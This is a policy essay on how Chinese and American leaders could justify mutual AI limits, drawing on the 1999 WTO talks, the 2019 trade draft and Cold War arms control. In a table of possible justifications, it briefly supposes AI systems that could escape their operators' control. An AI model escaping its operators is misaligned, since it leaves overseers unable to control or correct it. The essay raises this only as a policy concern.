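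A limit that held both countries where they are now would leave the United States in front. If Trump thinks any limit would endanger the American lead, he may expect China to cheat, or he may want the lead to grow. A reliable way to check Chinese compliance could change his mind only if his concern is cheating. The public record does not show which explanation is closer to the truth.

Xi's willingness to accept limits is even less certain, because nobody has tested it. As long as Trump refuses, Xi can call for human control without having to slow down any Chinese company. At the same Shenzhen gathering, he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use more of both. He might also find a general slowdown attractive because American labs are ahead and would have more to lose from it. Washington would have to offer a specific limit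 that bound both countries and see whether he accepted it to learn his real position.

The remark about the shortage of time suggests a more ordinary explanation, that officials had a few days to prepare and postponed everything difficult. They may get another opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami at a summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be an informative first step, because a definition restricts no company and weakens neither country's competitive position. If the two governments still can't agree on one, Trump's dislike of regulation won't fully explain the failure, and distrust will look more important.

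## What could a Chinese leader say to justify AI limits?

Suppose Xi Jinping agreed with Washington to cap the computing power that companies in either country may use to train a model, and to let inspectors check. He would have to explain to party colleagues, generals and company bosses why China should hold back a technology he called an engine of growth in November. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has pointed out that the government has not yet said publicly what it wants from the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials have no agreed explanation to repeat.

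### Who could object?

Only the party leadership could formally stop Xi. Nakazawa (2019) explains in *How Xi Jinping's colleagues rejected an 'unequal' trade deal* that the Politburo has to approve every important decision. If the seven members of its Standing Committee disagree, they vote, and Xi has one vote like everyone else.

The security services and the army could object that limits would help an enemy. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six kinds of threat to China, including "hegemonic coercion" and the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that he also called military AI a key front in that contest. Having taken this position in writing, Chen can't easily welcome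 American inspectors.

Officials who deal with technology are divided. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes two camps in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit. Security hawks don't want China to depend on American chips, while development boosters want Chinese companies to have them. A cap on training would disappoint the boosters. The hawks might tolerate slower progress if it made China less dependent, but they would hate foreigners examining Chinese models.

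AI companies can't veto limits, but they can lobby the ministries and comply slowly. Even a modest duty to report test results would be new for many of them. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety evaluations with any release over the past year. Online nationalists can't veto limits either, but they can give a leader's rivals slogans, as they did in 1999.

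### How free is Xi?

One view is that none of these people could stop Xi. He abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, took a third term as party leader in 2022 and has filled the top posts with his own people. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi in the chain of command. Officials who have watched this are unlikely to organise against a treaty Xi wants. In Weeks's terms, China has moved from rule by a party elite towards personal rule, so Xi should have less to fear from conceding than Khrushchev did.

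The other view is that elites still constrain Xi and he has staked too much on national strength to be seen conceding. Nakazawa argued in 2019 that even Xi could not overturn a collective decision without his colleagues' consent. More recently, Beijing held up purchases of the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia, while officials argued about dependence on American chips. That suggests officials' opinions still matter, at least when Xi has not made up his mind.

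The first view is probably right that Xi's colleagues won't formally veto him, since he chose them and can purge them. But ministries, local governments and engineers must also obey AI limits, and they can delay without needing a vote. Personal rule also makes it harder for Xi to blame someone else if a concession goes wrong. In 1999 a less powerful leader survived an unpopular offer to the Americans partly because his premier took the blame.

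### Zhu Rongji comes home empty-handed

Premier Zhu Rongji arrived in the United States on 6 April 1999 to try to settle the terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). China had been negotiating with the WTO and its predecessor for 13 years. Zhu offered lower tariffs and more access for foreign companies to telecommunications, banking and insurance. According to *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith, 1999), the Politburo had apparently approved broad concessions in February, with the support of Jiang Zemin, the party leader.

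President Clinton's foreign-policy advisers wanted to accept Zhu's offer. His domestic advisers warned that Congress would reject any deal that did not give American unions and industries more protection, and Clinton sided with them. Zhu went home with little more than an agreement on agriculture. The US trade office then posted a 17-page list of China's concessions on its website, perhaps to rally American business or to stop the Chinese from backtracking. Everyone in China could now read how much Zhu had offered without getting the deal he wanted.

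Ministries that had kept quiet while Jiang supported the talks now complained. *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai, 2001) lists six ministries and a bureau that asked who had decided on the concessions and why nobody had consulted them. Wu Jichuan, the minister in charge of telecommunications, reportedly offered to resign. The Heritage Foundation's *Information Ministry Chief's Resignation is a Letter to Bill Clinton* interpreted the leak of his unhappiness to an American newspaper as a message that Chinese leaders had domestic politics too. If so, Wu was using a real grievance to bargain. People online called Zhu a traitor, and critics compared his terms to the "21 demands" of 1915, with which Japan had tried to reduce China to a colony.

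On 8 May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, and crowds stoned the US embassy in Beijing. Li Peng, Zhu's predecessor as premier and by then head of the legislature, reportedly used the anger to attack Zhu in the Politburo. According to Fewsmith, who cites interviews with anonymous Chinese observers, Li accused Zhu of failing to respect Jiang, misspeaking in America and reforming too fast. Li did not say that Zhu had exceeded his instructions or that China should stay out of the WTO. Khrushchev's colleagues had also preferred to attack his conduct rather than decisions they had shared in.

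Some military critics thought Jiang was the real traitor. In Fewsmith's account, Jiang agreed with Li's criticisms, which turned the anger towards Zhu. Lai cites reports that Jiang defended Zhu at a Politburo meeting, saying Zhu had stayed within the agreed limits and the Politburo was responsible. Both accounts could be true, because Jiang might have defended the policy while letting Zhu suffer for it.

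Jiang then began to sound tougher. He told an internal meeting that China had waited 13 years to join and could wait another 13. In June *People's Daily* ran an article comparing the United States to Nazi Germany, which Fewsmith thinks Jiang approved to show the army that he could be as harsh as anyone. The leadership also told the media to avoid sensational coverage of the WTO, which deprived the ministries and nationalists of their best outlet. Jiang took charge of the final talks himself before they began, and told Zhu that the whole Standing Committee should bear the responsibility. Clinton helped by telephoning Jiang twice that autumn.

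The two governments signed an agreement on 15 November. The Americans accepted that China would join as a developing country and dropped their demand that foreigners be allowed to control telecommunications companies. China accepted 12 years of safeguards against surges in its textile exports. Fewsmith judged the agreement to be roughly as strong as the one Clinton had refused, so the seven-month delay was due more to politics in both capitals than to the terms. It began because Clinton feared Congress, and Chinese opponents then helped to prolong it.

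By November supporters also had better arguments. Jiang could say that the world had recognised China as a great power. A study for the government used colour televisions to answer the argument that weak industries needed more time. When China opened that market, foreign brands took most of it, but within a few years Chinese manufacturers had driven them out.

### The 2019 trade draft

In early 2019 the first Trump administration wanted China to stop forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, to protect intellectual property and to cut subsidies. It also wanted these changes written into Chinese law. After five months of talks, the two teams had a draft of about 150 pages. On the night of Friday 3 May, Beijing sent Washington a heavily edited version. In all seven chapters, China had deleted its commitments to change its laws, according to *China Backtracked on Almost All Aspects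 of U.S. Trade Deal* (Lawder, Mason and Martina, 2019). By Nakazawa's count, 105 pages remained. A week later the United States raised its tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent.

The draft seems to have run into trouble when senior party figures saw it in late April. Some feared that the government would appear to be giving in to foreign pressure if the provisions became public, according to accounts cited in *What Derailed the U.S.-China Trade Talks?* (Dotson, 2019). Critics in the party called it an "unequal treaty", the term for agreements that foreign powers forced on imperial China. The phrase was especially powerful then because 4 May was the centenary of mass protests against such treaties (China-US Focus, 2019). State-owned companies and the ministries that protect them also had a financial reason to use it, since the deal threatened their subsidies.

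China's chief negotiator, Liu He, returned to Washington without his title of special envoy. He asked for a "balanced" text because "all countries have their dignity", according to *How China Really Sees the Trade War*. Shi Yinhong, a government adviser, complained that the Americans wanted "enormous, even hundreds" of changes to Chinese law, as Huang and Lee reported in *US accused of undermining trade talks by demanding 'hundreds' of changes*.

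It is still unclear who rejected the draft. Nakazawa thinks Xi's colleagues did and Xi had to go along. Dotson thinks Xi almost certainly intervened himself, because he has nationalist instincts and favours state control of the economy. Chinese leaders may also have thought Trump was eager enough for a deal to accept late changes. Only Nakazawa's explanation has others holding Xi back, and even he says Xi would never have compromised on anything that touched party rule. The following January the two governments signed a partial deal, in which the United States halved one set of tariffs from 15 to 7.5 percent, according to Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020).

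### What made these demands hard to defend?

Joining the WTO changed the Chinese economy at least as much as the 2019 draft would have, so the size of a concession can't be the whole explanation. China joined the WTO on rules that more than 130 other members also followed. Under the 2019 draft, it would have changed its laws because one foreign government, the United States, told it to, and it would have faced American tariffs if it fell short. That made it easy to compare the draft to the old treaties, whether or not the comparison was fair.

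The trouble in 1999 was that Zhu's concessions became public before the Americans had given anything, and in a list the Americans had written. The Chinese trade minister had to call the list inaccurate, and his officials later disputed 15 items on it. The ministries with the most to lose also felt that nobody had consulted them, so they attacked the procedure as well as the terms.

An AI agreement could repeat these mistakes. Xi would be in Zhu's position if a list of the models Washington wanted to restrict leaked and every model on it was Chinese. A clause requiring China to amend its AI laws, under threat of new chip controls, would closely resemble the 2019 draft. Xi could more easily defend the same limit if both governments passed their own laws on the same day and each could suspend its law when the other stopped complying.

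### The charge of containment

Xi would also have to answer the objection that AI safety is an American tool for holding China back. State media often make this charge, as in Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025). In August 2026 the editors of Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that the "control" Washington proposed would make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), they wanted the United States to prove first that its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Xi came close to making the charge himself in July, when he called for human control of AI but opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

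Some Chinese observers believe Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries. Some Chinese experts worry that joint testing would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies. Others expect that Congress or a later president would abandon an agreement and then use China's disclosures against it.

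It is hard to tell how widely Chinese people hold this view. State newspapers all take guidance from the same party, so twenty articles making the charge do not represent independent opinions. Around the May summit, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarised the views of three scholars and a leading think tank, all of whom supported some cooperation. One of the scholars, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also said that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. Objections to American rules therefore seem more common among experts than objections to all rules, although these experts also publish under censorship.

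American chip controls make the charge more believable. The United States has barred Nvidia's best chips from China since October 2022, and Dutch manufacturers can't sell China their most advanced chipmaking machines, as Asia Times (2026) recounts. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) describes limits on chips, chipmaking and cloud computing as a three-pronged containment strategy. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in July that China overtaking the United States in AI was the "biggest risk", greater than safety risks or job losses, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026). A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that any limit Bessent proposed was meant to preserve the American lead.

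The charge is weaker against a limit that binds American companies equally. In 2026, Chinese officials also gained their own reason to want such a limit. That spring, the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding ways to break into software, and refused to give Beijing access to it, Semafor reported. Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese networks were exposed.

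### What do surveys show?

Surveys suggest that most Chinese people like AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans, according to Lawfare. An academic quoted in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* says that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote to people in China.

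We can learn little from these answers about how the public would react to limits. Someone can think cars are worth the risk and still want a speed limit, and KPMG did not mention an agreement with the United States in its question. Respondents also live in a country where the government suppresses dissent, and most of the AI coverage they have read is positive. A serious accident could change their minds quickly.

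An older poll shows why such figures may mean little. Days after the WTO agreement of November 1999, a Chinese agency telephoned 1,156 people, and 98.9 percent agreed that joining was in China's interest. Six months earlier, protesters had been calling Zhu a traitor for offering similar terms. Perhaps the critics had always been few, or excited media coverage had changed opinion, or people gave a stranger on the telephone the safe answer. Any of these would help a leader defend a concession, so long as he controls the coverage. Chinese respondents in the experiments disapproved of giving way to American threats, which suggests that he would also need to avoid looking coerced.

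### Five possible justifications

| Justification | Who uses it now | Terms that would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, and therefore the party, must control a dangerous technology | Officials speak of human control; the step to party control is an inference | Limits on systems that could escape their operators, enforced by a Chinese agency |
| Two equal powers decided this together | Officials | The same duties for both countries, in a jointly written text |
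| China is leading the developing countries | Officials | A role for the UN or a Chinese-led body, and benefits for poorer countries |
| We gave limits and got chips | Officials criticise chip controls; commentators discuss an exchange | Relief that starts when the limits do and is hard to withdraw |
| The limits slow the leader more than us | Analysts | A ceiling above the present Chinese level |

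So far officials have offered these arguments for talks rather than for limits.

A Chinese leader could justify AI limits as a way to keep AI under human control. Xi has already called for such control, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by an American institute that studies the risk of losing control of AI, collects similar official statements going back to 2017. The argument should appeal to party leaders, whose earlier AI rules concentrated on political control of AI output. They would easily see that the party can't control an AI system that its own operators can't control. Xi could also present the limits as Chinese regulation, which would be hard to call a surrender.

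But many Chinese experts think their country already regulates AI more thoroughly than the United States does, so a sceptic could ask why it needs an agreement with Washington. Foreign inspection would be a bigger problem for the argument, because a leader who says that the party must control this technology can't easily let Americans examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A Chinese inspectorate would fit the argument better, if the Americans could be persuaded to trust it. The closest existing body may be the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it faces "substantial domestic challenges", according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

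**Equal standing.** A Chinese leader could cite the official description of China and the United States as leading AI powers. This is the best answer to critics who compare the limits to the unequal treaties, and it would probably do most to satisfy nationalists. The argument requires terms that treat both countries equally, including on inspections. Yuyuan Tantian's demand that American companies face the same audits is useful because Washington could meet it. An American president could ruin the argument by boasting that he had made China stop.

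**Leadership of developing countries.** China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing. Diplomats would like this justification, and it has a precedent in China's insistence on joining the WTO as a developing country. Generals and AI companies would gain little from it. It also conflicts with the claim of equal standing, because some Chinese analysts fear that a two-power arrangement would weaken China's position as a voice for poorer countries. Xi could reduce the conflict by taking the limits to the UN soon after agreeing on them with Washington. Poorer countries might still object if the limits stopped Chinese companies from releasing the cheap, open models those countries use.

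**Chips.** Accepting AI limits in exchange for relief from chip controls would counter the charge of containment more directly than any speech, because the controls are the main evidence for it. AI companies would welcome the chips. But chips would be a poor way to win over the security hawks, who don't want China to depend on American chips. The terms of the H200 sales have made the hawks more suspicious. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, which has raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The hawks might prefer relief from controls on chipmaking machines, which would help China make its own chips.

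Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, doubts that Washington will compromise on export controls. Even if it did, a later US president could restore the controls within weeks, and a Chinese leader who had accepted AI limits in return would look as if he had been tricked. Staged relief would be safer for him, such as a batch of export licences for each limit that takes effect.

A shared ceiling on AI ability could let the country that is behind catch up, while an immediate freeze would preserve the gap. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a scale of ability, the best Chinese model scores 80, and each gains 10 points every three months. If both countries freeze development immediately, the gap stays at 20 points for as long as the freeze lasts. If they agree instead on a ceiling of 120, the Americans reach it in six months and the Chinese in twelve, and the gap disappears.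 Estimates that Geopolitechs cited in May put Chinese models seven or eight months behind, close to the six-month lag in this example.

A limit on the largest models might also hurt China less because its strategy depends more on using AI than on building the most powerful system. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of the central bank, said in June that China's advantage lay in its many factories and uses for AI, and "was never about building the largest model". Economic officials and companies that sell AI to factories could accept this reasoning, but generals might not if they think the side with the most powerful model would win a war.

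Xi could make this argument only in private. If he said publicly that a ceiling would let China catch up, American opponents of the ceiling would quote him, and it might never take effect. He could explain to a closed Politburo meeting how the ceiling helps China in the race, then talk about human control of AI on television. Both justifications could be true, so a leak would embarrass him less than the secret trade over Turkey embarrassed Khrushchev in front of Castro.

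## What could an American president say to justify AI limits?

An American president who accepted the same cap on computing power and the same inspectors would face opponents with more formal power than Xi's opponents have. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the president can't dismiss any of them. Donald Trump has shown little wish to accept such limits. In September he wrote that AI needed only a "strong and smart" president as a guardrail, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But he could change his mind, and a successor takes office in January 2029.

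### Who could object?

Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Four days later, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) estimated that from January Democrats would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and around 256 of the 435 in the House. With exactly 54 Democrats in the Senate, an AI treaty backed by all of them would still need 13 Republicans to reach 67 votes, and one signed by Trump and backed by all 46 Republicans would need 21 Democrats. Either party could therefore block a treaty alone, and Democrats who want limits might hesitate to give Trump a success before the 2028 election.

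Both parties have members who distrust bargains with Beijing. Before Trump's visit in May, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said the president "must not sell America out to China", according to The Star's *Trump’s China trip highlights bipartisan shift in Washington’s approach to Beijing*. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, warned against letting trade talks reduce scrutiny of China's technological ambitions. Few members of either party opposed the summit, so they seem to object to concessions more than to talking. Even without the 34 Senate votes needed to block a treaty, opponents of a deal could add new chip controls to the annual defence bill, and China might treat those as a breach.

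Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, have put $79 million of AI industry money into 68 House and Senate races, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

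The money bought few victories in close races. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. A bad year for Republicans explains some of these results. Legislators may still avoid the subject to keep such money out of their races, but they now have less reason to think the industry can end their careers.

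The companies might also split differently over an agreement with China than over state laws. A company that fights a state law because Chinese rivals would ignore it should object less to a limit that binds those rivals too, provided it trusts the inspections.

### Who might support limits?

Most Americans want more control over AI than Trump has offered. In a September poll, 64 percent of adults, including 54 percent of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Trump's voters mostly agree, with only 13 percent wanting the federal government to leave AI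 to the market in a poll published in May (Politico 2026, *Poll*).

A president would probably do better to describe a cap on AI as a safety standard than as a ban. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21.

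Opinion is less settled when pollsters mention falling behind China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in a Politico poll from September, people split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters in particular valued the lead. Both polls had people weigh safety against the lead, but an agreement that also bound China would require voters to give up less.

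Support for a deal depends on how the pollster describes it. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned in May, interviewed only Republicans and found that 77 percent would support Trump in negotiating an AI agreement with China. The pollster told them that he could "force them to agree to American rules" and mentioned no limit on any American company. In *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, Salvador (2026) cited the poll as evidence that guardrails were "overwhelmingly popular among Americans", without mentioning that all the respondents were Republicans. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump.

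A University of Maryland survey gives a fairer test, because respondents read arguments on both sides before answering. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports that 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that can fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two points. Majorities also found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could help enemies, but most respondents still supported the treaty. The proposed treaty was not a bargain with China, though.

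Populists in both parties could turn this unease into votes. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two months later Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, called for a halt to building AI data centres. Voters have since rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an October study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But people who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills may not care about a treaty limiting AI.

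Right-wing populists would also object to giving China chips in return for AI limits, though chips would be a Chinese leader's best answer to the charge that the limits are containment. American Compass, a populist-right think tank, promotes "America-First" export controls under the title "Stop Selling the Rope" alongside its survey *Disfavored Nation* (2026).

### How did Kennedy and Obama win over hawks?

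In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, supported it on condition that the government continue testing underground, keep its weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviets cheated, and get better at detecting foreign tests. President Kennedy accepted these safeguards and confirmed them in a letter to the Senate's leaders. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, identifies Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, as a crucial endorser.

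Kennedy's promises had a drawback, because they gave the officers and laboratories a protected programme outside the treaty. The United States continued testing underground until 1992.

Barack Obama used military spending to seek Senate support for New START, the treaty he signed with Russia in 2010 that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. When he sent it to the Senate in May, he promised $80 billion to modernise American nuclear forces, more than he would have chosen to spend. After Republicans gained seats in that November's midterms, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years.

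The money was meant mainly to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican whip, whom many colleagues trusted to judge the treaty for them. Officials contacted him at least thirty times in fifteen months, but he still came out against it. The White House kept offering the same package and won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker. It also recruited former Republican secretaries of state and a senior general. The Senate approved New START in December by 71 votes to 26, and about a third of the Republicans who voted supported it.

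### The extra price for doves

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that Obama had to pay so much because senators considered him a dove. The hawk's advantage in survey experiments appears in the Senate as a lower price. They set out the reasoning in a mathematical model. If the home country spends a share *m* of its resources on its forces and the foreign country spends *f*, a politician values the result at

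(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of what the two states are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which is higher for more hawkish politicians.

Suppose *m* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.25. Cutting *m* to 0.25 while the foreign country cuts nothing raises the value to a dove with *g* = 1 from 1.245 to 1.250, but lowers the value to a hawk with *g* = 1.44 from 1.485 to 1.470. The hawk will therefore make the cut only if he expects the foreign country to cut too.

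In the model, the president knows whether the other state will keep its word, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. If a hawkish president signs the treaty, the senator can infer that it is safe. If a dovish president signs, the senator can't tell, because a strong enough dove would sign even an unsafe treaty. A hawkish specialist who knows the facts can reassure the senator by endorsing the treaty, and can demand something from the president in return. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about this deal, because the specialist would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

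Kreps and colleagues then compared two pairs of treaties, using presidential archives, interviews and published accounts.

| Treaty | President | What he paid senators or officers | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Submarine and bomber programmes he already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A rise in defence spending of about 4 percent, when he had asked for 3 | No vote |
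| SORT, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion for nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Carter came close to winning Senate approval for the SALT II treaty. Sam Nunn, a Democrat whose opinion on defence influenced other senators, asked for defence spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent after inflation and seemed to be leaning towards the treaty. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on getting it ratified.

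Comparing four treaties can't isolate the effect of a president being a dove. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 and 2010, when Democratic presidents sought approval, than when Republican presidents did. Kreps and colleagues also admit that a senator who wants to deny the other party a victory behaves just like a sincere hawk. Still, the treaties' terms don't easily explain why New START met more Senate opposition than SORT, because New START's cuts were by some counts shallower.

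For AI limits, the equivalent promise might be money for cyber defence or for military systems the agreement left alone. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to what Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might object to a promise of another round of chip controls. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties. An AI agreement would affect some of the country's richest companies, so a president might have to satisfy more people than in arms control.

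### Where did the Republican hawks go?

By this reasoning, Trump's talks with Xi should be doing him serious political harm. Walker writes in *Slouching Toward Beijing*, for the Reagan Institute in Washington, that "President Trump is not a China hawk." Dan Blumenthal, a defence official under George W. Bush, calls Trump "the key dove" in *Trump's disappearing China hawks*, a Politico article from May 2026. Yet his party's hawks have done him almost no political harm, because most of them have stopped arguing with him.

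As early as September 2025, hawks still raised concerns but rarely challenged Trump over AI chip sales to China, or over the TikTok law he kept declining to enforce, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. Democrats wanted to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the sales, but no Republican joined them. A spokesperson for Jim Banks, a senator who favours restricting chip exports, said that he "trusts the president's judgment".

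In May, months after the government approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, Huang flew to Beijing on Trump's plane. Steve Daines, a Republican senator, said he was "thrilled". Mike Rounds, who had worked on bills to restrict China's access to chips, now supported exporting some American technology. Several such bills had reached the floor, but none had passed. Trump's first administration included officials who argued for pressure on China, such as Mike Pompeo and John Bolton. Their successors have gone along with Trump's wish for deals.

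Some dissent remained. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, publicly opposed the chip sales in 2025. Walker wants Congress to block further sales and complains that every planned summit gives Beijing a way to delay American action. Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Trump in *Xi Comes to Washington* to reject any agreement that weakened chip controls. He also told officials to be sceptical of AI guardrails they could not verify or enforce.

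The hawks may never have been much of a constraint. Some opinion has changed, and more than half of Americans now favour cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Rounds also gave a reason for his position, which is that China has less need to develop its own chips if it uses American ones.

Trump has probably only suspended the constraint that China hawks place on a president. Republicans kept writing bills against chip sales, which suggests they still worry about China, but they avoided a fight with him over the bills. The chip sales were also easier for hawks to accept than a cap on training would be, because the sales helped an American company and a cap would restrict several. Trump could probably persuade more Republican senators to accept AI limits than any Democrat could, but his influence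 over them may weaken as 2028 approaches, and his successor won't inherit it.

### Five arguments a president could use

A president could argue that the United States should set the rules while it is ahead. Moolenaar wants to deal with China "from a position of strength", and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, insists that America is "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI. Hawks and many Trump voters could accept a deal on this basis. For the argument to hold, the terms would have to preserve America's lead, for example by freezing both countries at their current level and leaving chip controls in place. A Chinese leader could hardly defend such terms, because his critics say that preserving America's lead is the purpose of AI limits.

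The argument from strength also depends on Americans believing that the United States is ahead, and few do. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 18 percent of men and 7 percent of women said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 31 percent of men and 41 percent of women said China was. People who think China is ahead would expect a freeze to preserve its lead.

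A president could more easily defend limits meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Semafor reported that Bessent said the talks should "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and Salvador makes the same case. In the ARI poll, 83 percent of Republican voters were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, and 81 percent would let the government delay a system that experts considered a serious threat. Hawks can accept this argument if they believe China's government also fears such attacks, even if they doubt its goodwill.

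For this argument to be true, both countries would have to test models for help with biological weapons and hacking, protect them from theft and hold back the ones that failed. But it gives little reason to limit the size of the models a company trains for its own use, or what either army does with them. A senator could reasonably object that no terrorist group is about to build a giant data centre. The argument would also be much less persuasive if investigators traced a major cyberattack to the Chinese government itself.

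A more modest precedent is the direct teletype link between leaders that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, is open to AI talks because he thinks the two most powerful countries need "some baseline relationship". Doves and most military officers could accept that, though Walker mocks the Pentagon's "Obama-style embrace" of contacts with the Chinese military. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September fits the precedent well.

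A crisis line only helps if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A few more refusals like that would make the line look useless. Even a working line doesn't restrict anyone's AI, so the precedent could justify a duty to report accidents but not a cap on training.

Protecting workers and families would probably appeal most to populists and to the wider public. About 8 in 10 adults want the government to make protecting workers a priority. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the highway he uses. But a cap on the largest models would not keep those trucks off the road. The president would need to pair the agreement with laws on specific uses of AI, such as driverless trucks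 and chatbots for children. Otherwise, the first big layoffs after the signing would discredit him.

Companies can tell Congress that protecting American jobs would hand the market to Chinese rivals, but that objection would no longer hold if those rivals had to follow the same rules. Trump would be a poor advocate for such rules outside his own party, since only 26 percent of registered voters approved of his handling of AI in a November poll that EconoTimes reported.

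The fifth argument is that the United States would check China's compliance instead of trusting it. Ronald Reagan repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" about the 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. Salvador says technical verification could make an AI deal work without "blind trust". Harding objects to guardrails that nobody can check or enforce, so he could in principle accept ones that can be checked and enforced. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of respondents and 82 percent of Republicans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

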